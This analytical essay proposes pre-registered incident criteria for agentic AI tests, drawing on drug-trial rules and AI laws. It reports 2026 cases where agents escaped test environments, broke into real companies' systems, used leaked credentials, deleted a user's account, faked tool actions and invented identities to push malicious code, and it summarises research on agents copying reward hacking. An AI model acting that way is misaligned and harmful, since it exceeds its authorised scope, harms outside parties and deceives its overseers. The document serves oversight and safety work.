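Some psychology journals go further and publish registered reports. The journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

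This large gap has at least two possible causes. Researchers who write registered reports have less freedom to hunt for a positive result, and journals cannot reject the reports for a negative one. Scheel and colleagues consider both causes plausible but cannot tell from their data how much each contributes. Researchers were also not randomly assigned to a format, so they may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

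Pre-registration without advance review has a weaker record. When another group of psychologists paired 193 pre-registered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones, the average share of positive results was 69% in the pre-registered studies and 68% in the others. The pre-registered studies did seem better planned. They were more than twice as likely to include a calculation of how many participants were needed, and their median sample was 216 instead of 116. These psychologists counted many more results per paper than Scheel and colleagues did, so the percentages from the two projects are not directly comparable. The similar rates are still a good reason to doubt that pre-registration does much by itself.

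### Plans that people don't follow

A registered plan does little if researchers depart from it without saying so, and they often do. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 with its protocol or registry entry. They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each. Goldacre and colleagues counted declared changes as correct.

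They sent the five journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they got. All five journals were listed as endorsing the reporting standard that these trials had breached.

COMPare measured how often papers differ from plans. It did not try to establish why they differed, or whether the changes made treatments look better. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite has some evidence on the second question. Eight of the studies it covered had checked how switching outcomes affected significance, and they found that switching favored significant outcomes in half the trials.

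Psychologists followed their plans no more closely. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, collected the 38 plans behind the first papers to earn a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They excluded 11 because they could not tell which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details. Of the other 27 studies, two followed the plan completely, one disclosed every change, and 24 had at least one change that they did not fully disclose. The true number could be higher, because Claesen and colleagues gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four papers, or 28% of those assessed, either kept to the plan or disclosed every departure.

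Many departures from a pre-registered plan are harmless or even sensible. One team in Claesen and colleagues' sample planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and said so. Other teams may discover an error in the plan, or find that the data violate an assumption of the planned test. But 13 of the 27 studies had undisclosed changes to the statistical analysis, and 12 had undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding data, which are the choices that create forking paths.

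Registration was still useful in these projects, because without the plans Goldacre and colleagues would have had nothing to compare the papers with. But someone had to make the comparison, which took between one and seven hours per trial, and the journals mostly had not done it. A lab that files incident criteria but never has anyone compare them with its report should expect similar results.

### The case against

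Some critics consider pre-registration redundant. They argue that a strong theory already dictates what to measure and how to analyse it, so a registered plan adds nothing. If the theory is weak, they say, a registered prediction is just a guess, and we learn little when it comes true. The criticism has some merit, since forking paths matter less when real effects are large and measurements are precise, according to the American Scientist article.

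A theory rarely determines how to analyze the data as fully as the people who hold it believe. Gelman and Loken compare two 2013 studies from the same journal that started from similar evolutionary ideas about women's fertility. One team claimed that ovulation changes how women vote, and the other that women are more likely to wear red or pink when they are most fertile. The teams counted different days of the cycle as fertile and excluded different participants. The clothing study reported an effect across all the women, while the voting study reported opposite effects for single and married women. Each team found significance with its own choices. The clothing team insisted that it had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believed this but still doubted the result, because that hypothesis was compatible with many different analyses.

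A pre-registered plan also lets outsiders check a researcher's claim that theory determined the analysis. If it did, writing the analysis down beforehand takes very little effort.

*An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) compares pre-registration with stricter significance thresholds, sensitivity analyses, and abandoning the Neyman-Pearson approach of testing hypotheses at fixed error rates. Of these alternatives, sensitivity analysis, or repeating the analysis under different choices to see whether the answer changes, is probably the most useful for AI testers. It can reveal that a conclusion depends on a choice nobody recognized as one when planning the study. But testers still have to pick which other choices to try and decide which answer to act on when the answers disagree.

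### A safety result that depends on the scorer

AI safety tests have forking paths too. For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras registered a plan before testing six models on four sets of safety questions. The models answered both directly and inside three kinds of "scaffold", software that plays much the same role as a harness. The tests produced 60,112 scored answers.

One set of questions tests whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. To decide what counts as a refusal, a program can search the answer for typical refusal phrases, or a second AI model can read the answer and judge it. The two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

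Gringras then compared five exploratory findings under both methods. The keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. On one measure, DeepSeek V3.2 got worse by 14.2 percentage points according to the keyword search but improved by 3.6 points according to the AI judge. The estimated rate at which information leaked between steps of a scaffold was 39.3% with one method and 4.4% with the other. Unlike the false findings in the $1 - 0.95^k$ example, these differences have little to do with chance, so collecting ten times as many answers would not have made the two methods agree.

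The registered plan specified the AI judge, but an earlier version of the paper used the keyword search. Gringras disclosed this in the current version and returned to the plan. Registration did not prevent the departure, but it gave Gringras and readers a fixed plan to refer back to. It also did not prevent an ordinary mistake. The questions Gringras had registered as a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, turned out to test factual knowledge about AI. Gringras kept them as a control, added proper sycophancy questions in an addendum, and listed the other departures from the plan in a table.

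The study's main result also shows how test artifacts can distort safety scores. One scaffold, which splits each question into parts for separate calls to the model, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions, four of the five models tested regained 40% to 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth regained nothing. So a good part of the apparent safety problem came from how the test presented its questions. The rest is harder to explain, because restoring the options also changed the prompt in other ways.

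### Seventeen registered experiments on agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is good evidence that pre-registration can keep pace with agent testing, even though testing agents is messier than scoring answers to fixed questions. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether they pick up cheating from one another. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking the rules. Among agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record of their teammates' work, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

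Before each experiment, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the design, the number of agents, the main outcome and the analysis code. It also gave a predicted range for each result, which makes a failed prediction hard to explain away. Vaid dated and explained any later amendments. Vaid also pooled the results across experiments, but disclosed in the paper that this step was planned only afterwards and treated the original tests as the ones that count.

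The weak point is that Vaid stored the protocols in the project's own repository, though he has promised to release them with the published article. Until then, outsiders have to take the dates on trust, which registering a plan with a third party is supposed to prevent.

Vaid also had to classify individual pieces of work, as anyone applying incident criteria would. The paper defines cheating as code that names specific test inputs, adjusts a value against the rules to satisfy a test, or modifies the test file. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and AI readers checked them against the definition without knowing which condition each agent had been in. In the first experiment, the readers confirmed 78% of what the program flagged. Vaid then revised the program, and in the next six experiments the readers confirmed at least 99%. Incident criteria would probably need a similar trial run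 before anyone relied on them.

### Averages and single events

Even so, Vaid mainly tested claims about rates, as did the heart trials and the psychology papers. If a reader misjudges one submission in a thousand, the rate hardly changes. With incident criteria, the single event matters. Misclassifying the six break-in runs in Anthropic's first review would have changed its conclusion, while misclassifying six of the others would probably have changed nothing. A tester cannot rely on errors averaging out, and has no obvious equivalent of the 5% level.

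Scientists mostly want to find something, and pre-registration limits how many ways they can find it. A lab that has just tested its own product would often prefer to find nothing, and each possible excuse for an event gives it another way to do so, just as each extra analysis gives a scientist another way to find something. Suppose there are five possible excuses, such as a misleading prompt or a misconfigured network, and each has a one-in-five chance of fitting an event that is truly serious. If they are independent, at least one will fit $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, of the time. Criteria written beforehand can reduce that chance by specifying which excuses count, and for which events.

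In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that in studies of how much AI helps people do harm, missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They therefore recommend larger samples and more lenient corrections for multiple tests. They also call pre-registration essential and want government AI institutes to run a secure version of it.

The hardest difference to deal with is that researchers know what main outcome they are registering, while testers cannot foresee every incident. Vaid could define cheating in a sentence because every problem had the same kind of planted fault. AISI had not anticipated what its agents did, and a list written in advance would probably not have included an agent inventing supporters for its code. A more general rule, such as one covering any attempt to change a system outside the test, would have covered it without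 anyone having to imagine the details. General rules will miss some events too. For those, testers can reasonably follow COMPare's treatment of new outcomes and add a category afterwards, as long as they declare that it is new.

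## Listing the events that count as serious

Incident criteria start with a list of the events that will count as serious. Drug researchers have used such a list for three decades. When a patient in a trial falls ill, the company testing the drug has a motive to call the illness minor or blame something else. An international conference therefore drew up a shared definition for regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States, and the definition leaves the company little room to argue.

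### The rule from drug trials

In the United States, the definition appeared in *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), a guideline from the FDA, the national drug regulator. An adverse event is any unwelcome medical occurrence in a patient who has received the drug, whether or not the drug caused it. The event is serious if it kills the patient, puts them at immediate risk of dying, requires a hospital admission or a longer stay, causes a lasting or significant disability, or is a birth defect.

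"Serious" here is different from "severe", which describes only how intense a reaction is. A severe headache is usually of little medical importance, while a reaction that looks mild is serious if it puts the patient in hospital. An event counts as "life-threatening" only if the patient was at risk of death at the time, not if it might have killed them had it been worse.

A list of serious outcomes makes it hard to reframe an event, because explaining the event, however well, doesn't change its class. A drug company can't easily dispute that a patient went to hospital, since the hospital has a record of the admission, even if it can argue for months about whether its drug caused the patient's heart attack. Anthropic's first verdict on its 2026 break-ins, that they were closer to a harness failure than an alignment failure, was a claim about cause. Under a rule like the FDA's, the break-ins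 would still have been serious even if that claim was entirely correct.

The FDA guideline requires a company to report a reaction quickly only when it is serious, unexpected and reasonably suspected to come from the drug. The company has seven days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening and 15 days otherwise. It judges "unexpected" against a document it wrote earlier, usually the brochure it gives to the trial's doctors. If the brochure mentions only hepatitis, the first case of fulminant hepatitis, a sudden and extreme form, still counts as unexpected. Anthropic called the behavior in its incidents a worse form of problems it had already described in earlier models. Under the drug-trial rule, that greater severity would be a reason to report quickly.

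The rule does not transfer perfectly, because doctors in a trial see the patient, whereas the victim of an escaped agent may be a company that has noticed nothing, like two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases. A tester who waits for evidence of harm might never get it. The list for an agentic test should therefore consist mainly of events that the tester can detect in its own logs, such as a connection to an outside machine.

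### Three American laws with one definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers of very large AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes to them or theft of them, resulting in death or bodily injury;
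- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that one incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

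A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in the summer of 2026, and it probably did not cover most of that summer's events. Nobody reported deaths, injuries or damage anywhere near $1 billion. That leaves the clause on deceiving the developer, and only OpenAI's case comes close to it. Some of OpenAI's agents faked tool actions in a test meant to measure hacking rather than deception. But the known fakes were small, and a lawyer could dispute whether they demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its own incidents. The agent in AISI's test invented identities, but it used them on an outside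 software maintainer, not the developer.

SB 53's exemption for evaluations designed to elicit deception is sensible, because a lab that deliberately tests for deception should not have to file a report each time its model deceives. However, the exemption depends on what the tester intended, and a tester could describe that intention broadly after an embarrassing event. A dated statement written before the first run could prevent this, for example by specifying that the test is meant to elicit only attacks on the assigned machine, but SB 53 does not require one.

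New York adopted California's definition after considering a wider one. In June 2025, legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that could have made companies report "alarming behavior from the models themselves", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The governor then negotiated changes, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original article with one that uses California's four categories. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment in March 2026 and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same four categories and takes effect on the same day.

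New York and Illinois are stricter than California about timing. In both states, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room to argue that an investigation is still under way. Illinois also requires the report to explain why the event qualifies, so the developer has to apply the definition to the facts in writing.

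Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have in effect created a national standard. If so, that standard does not clearly cover any of the 2026 break-ins, though it arguably covers one.

### Europe's wider definition and its exemption

The EU's AI Act uses lower thresholds. Article 3(49), quoted in DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four outcomes: death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

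act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a separate article, 55(1)(c), requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) interprets the definition for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, but doesn't cover general-purpose models. Developers of those models have to rely on the safety chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply.

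The Code's deadlines for a first report depend on the type of event. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The longest deadline is 15 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), and the company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the duty to report also covers disruption that a model is "reasonably suspected" of having caused.

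The Hugging Face attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, and some of Anthropic's break-ins probably count as serious breaches too. If the database that Claude Opus 4.7 entered held personal data about Europeans, the fundamental-rights category might also apply. The refused code in AISI's test led to no harm, so it probably would not have qualified.

OpenAI filed a serious incident report, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article on a training company's site. It is hard to say whether the law required one, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies when a model escapes from a test environment that was supposed to be closed. A lab could argue that it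 set up a laboratory test and that an accident does not change this, while a regulator could argue that an agent on another company's servers is operating in the real world, whatever the lab planned. The exemption also seems a poor fit for the OpenAI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The Commission is now testing these arguments. Both labs had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, found insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In October the office sent formal requests for information. It asked leading developers, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape. A lawyer whom The Next Web quoted in August pointed out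 that refusing such a request or giving misleading answers is itself punishable.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, December 6, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. These could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it was assessing the labs' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that view, a lab could be at fault for poor preparation even if it was not required to report an incident. A dated list of foreseeable events would then be useful evidence that the lab had prepared.

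More labs may face the same legal question. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes another case, at Google, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test after guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Legal definitions are rarely tested on real events before they take effect. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up their own criteria, based on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance, and tested them on real events. The criteria are meant to help governments decide which incidents need an international response, so the thresholds are far too high for a single lab's test, but the design problems the researchers found are still relevant.

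A user of the framework works through eight questions:

1. Did AI contribute to the event?
2. Do existing rules exclude the field, as they often do for military uses?
3. Does the event require immediate escalation, as help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of developer control would?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier events?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
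6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Is there irreversible damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

Gomez and colleagues applied these questions to ten incidents. Five came out as "escalate": a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Claude Code, mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and the seeding of AI training data with Russian propaganda. Two came out as "alert": an exposed database at the AI agent platform Moltbook and a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

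The other three cases did not qualify under the framework. One was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Another involved military targeting systems, which existing rules exclude. In the third, OpenAI had allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, but the AI had not helped to cause the attack.

In this small trial, the same people wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results. They had no independent list of which incidents deserved escalation, so an accuracy rate can't be calculated from the results. They also acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The deepfake case shows how much judgment was involved. They counted it as meeting the severity threshold of level 4 out of 5, although it scored only level 3 in each category of harm when they applied the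 scale's own definitions.

Gomez and colleagues found four common designs that cause rules to miss incidents. One is requiring confirmed harm, which many laws do even for dangers that someone could have stopped earlier. SB 53 is slightly worse on this point than they suggest. They quote a definition from its whistleblower chapter that counts property damage after someone steals a model's weights, but the definition that governs reporting counts only death and bodily injury.

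Most rules also assess events one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One image might look like a moderate harm, but the total was severe.

Some wording is too vague to test in practice. A developer can't search its logs for an "infringement of obligations" protecting fundamental rights until someone has defined which obligations count and how a violation would appear in the data. A precise rule can also miss serious incidents if its threshold is too high. A breach that affects 10,000 people could fall well short of both of California's thresholds. The EU's rules for financial firms (DORA) instead use several moderate thresholds, such as disruption lasting more than 24 hours or affecting more than 100,000 clients.

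Other harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule based on single events would trigger either constantly or never, so Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate rises above an agreed baseline. The FDA guideline similarly covers an increase in a known serious reaction. Such a rule could have flagged the rise in out-of-bounds probing at OpenAI.

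I would change one thing before using the framework in an agentic test.

Its first question is about cause, so it excluded the ricin plot while the plot's cause was still unknown. In the first hours after an agent does something strange, usually nobody knows the cause. The drug-trial order is safer because the tester decides whether the event is serious before investigating why it happened. Gomez and colleagues did leave intent out of their criteria, partly because people can rarely determine it when they first sort events. Anthropic's trouble with its models' stated beliefs supports that choice.

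### Events that count before anyone is hurt

Under a well-established public health rule in the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, whether or not anyone has died. Gomez and colleagues argue that this kind of trigger makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

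An agent that has reached the internet often meets the first and last of these conditions. It can act within minutes, and in the Hugging Face case neither company could see both the agents and the damage. Severe harm is less certain, since most outside connections would probably do no damage. But a tester can't identify the harmless ones quickly enough, and stopping to check is a minor disruption compared with a break-in. Outside contact should therefore be on the list whether or not it has hurt anyone.

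Near misses need a tighter rule, because people can imagine how almost any event could have become a disaster. The FDA's definition of "life-threatening" excludes hypothetical deaths for much the same reason. A workable rule for tests is to count an event as a near miss if it meets all but one of a listed trigger's conditions and the tester can name the safeguard or piece of luck that prevented the last one. AISI's case counts because a maintainer refused the agent's malicious code. A case where an agent only writes about attacking a company does not count, although the agent's reasoning may still be worth recording as evidence of dangerous conduct.

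International aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame. Gomez and colleagues found no binding rule that requires anyone to report near misses involving AI, so for now a lab has to write its own rule.

The list also needs a rule for small events that share a cause, because different people often see each one. DORA requires financial firms to combine related incidents that share a root cause. OpenAI's staff treated the warning signs of May, June and July 2026 as largely separate. Grouping can also reduce the number of incidents. If one wrong network setting produces the same event in 300 runs, the tester can explain them all as one incident.

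### A draft list for 2,000 runs

Suppose a lab plans 2,000 runs of a capture-the-flag test, 200 a day for ten days. Each agent gets a command line on its own machine and one assigned target, where the flag is hidden. The test environment is closed, with no route to the internet, but all the agents download software from one internal server. The lab has switched off the filters that normally block hacking and left the model's safety training in place. Before the first run, it drafts this list of serious incidents:

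| Trigger event | Record that shows it |
|---|---|
| 1. Traffic from a run reaches a machine outside the test environment | Network log |
| 2. An agent logs in to, runs code on or changes a machine other than its own and its assigned target | Logs from every machine in the environment |
| 3. An agent uses a password or access key that the lab did not plant or issue | List of planted and issued credentials, checked against the transcript |
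| 4. One run leaves information that another run reads | Log of the shared software server |
| 5. An agent disables, alters or falsifies logging, monitoring or scoring | Second copy of the logs, out of the agents' reach |
| 6. An agent tries to send a message, payment or file to a real person or organisation | Transcript and network log |
| 7. A program or account that an agent created is still active after its run ends | Scan of the machines after each run |
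| 8. Any other event that a named decider judges to have endangered someone outside the test or to have required a person to step in | The decider's written entry |

The lab also requires a written entry for each near miss and counts five near misses with the same cause as one serious incident.

None of the first seven rows depends on what the agent believed or whether the lab made a mistake. Each row also lists a record, because a trigger is useless if nobody collects the data for it. Gomez and colleagues make the same point about laws, which sometimes set thresholds that no one has the information to apply.

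The grouping rule matters because a pattern is easy to miss when near misses are reviewed separately. Suppose agents try to reach an outside address in ten of a test's 2,000 runs (0.5%), and the firewall blocks them every time. If a different person reviews each day's runs, each reviewer sees about one near miss and can reasonably dismiss it. Only someone who counts all ten would notice that agents keep trying to get out.

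Some of these attempts will have ordinary explanations, such as a program that checks for updates when it starts. The lab can list the update address in advance as expected traffic. The FDA guideline has a similar provision for trials where death is the outcome under study. The company and regulators can agree beforehand to treat certain serious events as part of the disease and leave them out of routine fast reporting.

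The list will also catch events that turn out to be harmless. For example, o1-preview's use of an exposed control interface would count as a serious incident under the second trigger, although OpenAI judged it to be normal troubleshooting. That seems acceptable if the fixed response is modest, such as holding that task until someone has read the transcript, and the lab had a misconfiguration to repair anyway. If 1% of 2,000 runs set off a trigger and each takes half an hour to check, the lab spends ten hours on checks. At 10% it spends 100 hours, and staff will probably start to ignore the list. The lab can estimate the rate beforehand by applying the draft list to transcripts from an earlier test.

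The list has to suit the test. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so the first trigger would have fired in almost every run and AISI would have learned nothing from it. For a test like that, the tester could allow agents to read web pages but count logging in, posting or uploading as serious.

### Events that nobody foresaw

No list can include every serious event. The draft above fits the events of 2026 well because they had already happened when it was written, but the next unexpected incident may look quite different.

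General wording will cover some unexpected events, and the eighth trigger is meant to cover the rest. A similar clause in the FDA guideline calls for medical judgment about unlisted events that may endanger the patient or require treatment to prevent a listed outcome. The guideline includes examples, such as convulsions that do not lead to a hospital stay, to give doctors some idea of how broad the clause is.

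A catch-all clause brings back some of the after-the-fact judgment that the list was supposed to remove, and a decider who works for the lab may find reasons not to use it. Three restrictions would limit these problems. The lab should name the decider before the test. The clause should only add events, so that nobody can use it to excuse one of the other seven triggers. The decider should write down the reasons for each decision to use the clause or not, because otherwise nobody will know which events the decider chose not to count.

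In drug trials, a reaction qualifies as drug-related if either the health professional who reports it or the company suspects that the drug caused it, so the company can't overrule the professional. As a further safeguard, a lab could similarly name two reviewers, one from outside the lab, and let either declare an incident serious. The outside reviewer would need access to the transcripts, which labs have often been reluctant to give.

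### Labs that define incidents narrowly

A lab could also write a list so narrow that almost nothing would count as serious. It might include only the theft of customer records from a real company, which would exclude most of what agents did in 2026. Registering the list would let others see how narrow it was, but the lab could still truthfully report that no serious incidents had occurred.

Drug companies cannot narrow the definition of a serious event because they do not write it. AI testing similarly needs outsiders to set a minimum list of serious events, which labs can extend but not shorten. A short list would cover most known cases: outside contact, access to unassigned machines, interference with monitoring and a catch-all clause. Each lab could adapt the details to its own test environments.

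It is harder to decide who should set the floor. Legislators have the authority, but three American states have settled on a definition that would not have covered most of the 2026 events, and New York dropped a wider one before adopting it. A government institute such as AISI has more technical knowledge and could revise a list faster, but it can't force labs to use the list. The Code of Practice is perhaps the closest to a workable floor at present because it already treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable, but its research exemption makes it unclear how far the Code applies to testing.

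Labs would also have less reason to resist a wide list if a serious incident did not automatically become a public scandal. The Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes, and the California Legislature exempted incident reports from public-records requests. But when reports are secret, outsiders can't check how a lab applied its list. California will instead publish an annual summary of incidents with the companies' names removed, so readers will see how many reports the state reviewed but won't be able to compare labs.

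## Telling a test artifact from a safety-relevant incident

When an event on the list occurs, someone at the lab will ask whether it was a real incident or just an artifact of the test. That question has three parts: what happened and to whom, what caused it, and what it shows about the model. People often identify the cause and think they have answered all three.

Suppose an engineer mistypes a network address, so that an agent's assigned target is a real dentist's server, and the agent breaks in as instructed. The lab has hacked a real business, but the typing error fully explains the incident, so nobody has learned anything about the model. Now suppose an agent in a properly sealed environment finds the lab's monitoring program and switches it off because the program slows down the task. The test worked as designed and nobody outside was harmed, but the lab should worry about the model.

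The fault was much the same in all four of Anthropic's 2026 cases: the internet was open by mistake, and the prompt never said which systems were in scope. Anthropic's September assessment found that the models still behaved very differently. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 each found reasons to continue despite the warning signs, while the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, tried to abort the task with a command that didn't work, and tried to give up seven more times. The exercises also differed, so this is not a clean comparison, but the shared fault alone could not have shown which model was trying to quit.

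Anthropic's answer to the first question also changed between July and September. In September, Anthropic added that Opus 4.7 had deleted a user's account at the company it attacked. The 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious package sounded like 15 victims in July, but Anthropic now believes they all belonged to security firms, which install new packages on purpose to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that firm's live database. Anthropic could establish all of this without knowing what either model believed.

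On July 28, 2026, METR published questions for outside investigators of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR put the scope and character of the misbehavior first and the root cause second, and accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Establishing what happened is usually much quicker. AISI knew within an hour that its agent had proposed malicious code to a real project, while Anthropic took until September to reach a considered view of its models' conduct. A lab that separates the three questions can report the facts immediately and leave the rest open.

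Some events, such as the attack on the dentist, fit the definitions of both test artifact and safety-relevant incident. The lab should class such an event as an incident and record the test fault as its cause. It should use the label "test artifact" only for events that could not have hurt anyone outside and that a fault in the test demonstrably explains.

### Grading the cause

Doctors who monitor drugs often can't tell whether a drug caused a reaction, because the patients were already ill. Many of them use the WHO-UMC scale, which the World Health Organization developed with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. An assessor considers the timing, other possible explanations, whether the reaction fades when the patient stops taking the drug (dechallenge), and sometimes whether it returns when the patient takes the drug again (rechallenge).

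The scale can be adapted to grade the claim that a fault in the test explains what the agent did:

| Grade | Drug reaction | Agentic test |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Timing fits, nothing else explains the reaction, it fades without the drug, and it returns on rechallenge if doctors need to try that | The behavior disappears when the lab repairs the fault and returns when the lab restores it |
| Probable | Timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and the reaction fades without the drug | The behavior disappears after the repair, and no other explanation fits well |
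| Possible | Timing fits, but illness or another drug could also explain the reaction | The fault was present, but the model's own tendencies could also explain the behavior, or nobody has re-run the task |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible | The behavior began before the agent met the fault, or continues without it |
| Conditional | Assessors need more data and expect to get it | Re-runs are under way |
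| Unassessable | The information is incomplete or contradictory, and nobody can fill the gaps | The records are missing or unreliable |

Only the top two grades should allow a lab to call an event a test artifact. Doctors are reluctant to give a patient a suspected drug again because a second dose could cause harm, but a lab can re-run a task hundreds of times in a sealed environment, so it has less excuse for settling for a grade of "possible".

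A lab should grade how likely each fault is to have caused the harm and, separately, how likely it is to have caused the model's conduct. In the Mythos 5 case, the open internet connection was certainly a cause of the harm, since the model could not have published anything without it. The false statement about internet access is a weaker explanation of the model's conduct. In July the right grade for it was "possible", because Anthropic had not yet re-run anything. In the September experiments, stronger evidence that the environment was real barely changed what the model did, which moved the grade towards "unlikely". It did not move all the way because an explicit statement that the machine was live did stop the original plan.

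An incident in a test can have causes that go back to the model's training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with some tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. It later scored Mythos 5 and a version with more of this training on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better. The median was 4 for Mythos 5 and 2 for the version with more of the training. Anthropic found no single root cause, but a lab that ended its investigation at the network setting would have fixed the network and left the training problem in place.

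Re-runs have weaknesses too. Anthropic usually restarted the model partway through a transcript, so the model could see its earlier misbehavior and might have kept misbehaving to stay consistent. In the longer re-runs, another Claude model made up the internet's replies. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on how to investigate why a model did something alarming, says a lab needs at least the full message history and copies of the file system. Even those may not be enough if the agent used live services that have since changed.

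### Writing down what the test is meant to produce

To apply the FDA's test for fast reporting (serious, unexpected and related to the drug), an AI tester needs a list of expected events. For the capture-the-flag test with 2,000 runs, the lab could list this behavior as expected:

- scanning the assigned target and guessing its passwords;
- writing attack code and running it on the assigned target;
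- using credentials that the lab planted;
- reading files on the agent's own machine, except those used for scoring;
- downloading packages from the internal software server.

Anything not on the list is unexpected. Most entries name a specific machine, because an entry such as "hacking" would also cover a break-in at a real company. A listed behavior is still unexpected if it is more severe than its entry describes, as in the FDA's hepatitis example. If the lab expects an agent to guess passwords, it should treat the guessing as unexpected when the agent floods the target with so many attempts that every run on the network fails.

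The list should contain only the behavior the test is designed to elicit, unlike a drug company's brochure, which includes known side effects. Anthropic had already reported that Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business test, and that Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials by reckless means. If a lab could list such behavior as expected, disclosing it once would excuse later occurrences. A list limited to what the test is meant to elicit would also provide the dated statement of purpose that SB 53's exemption for evaluations lacks.

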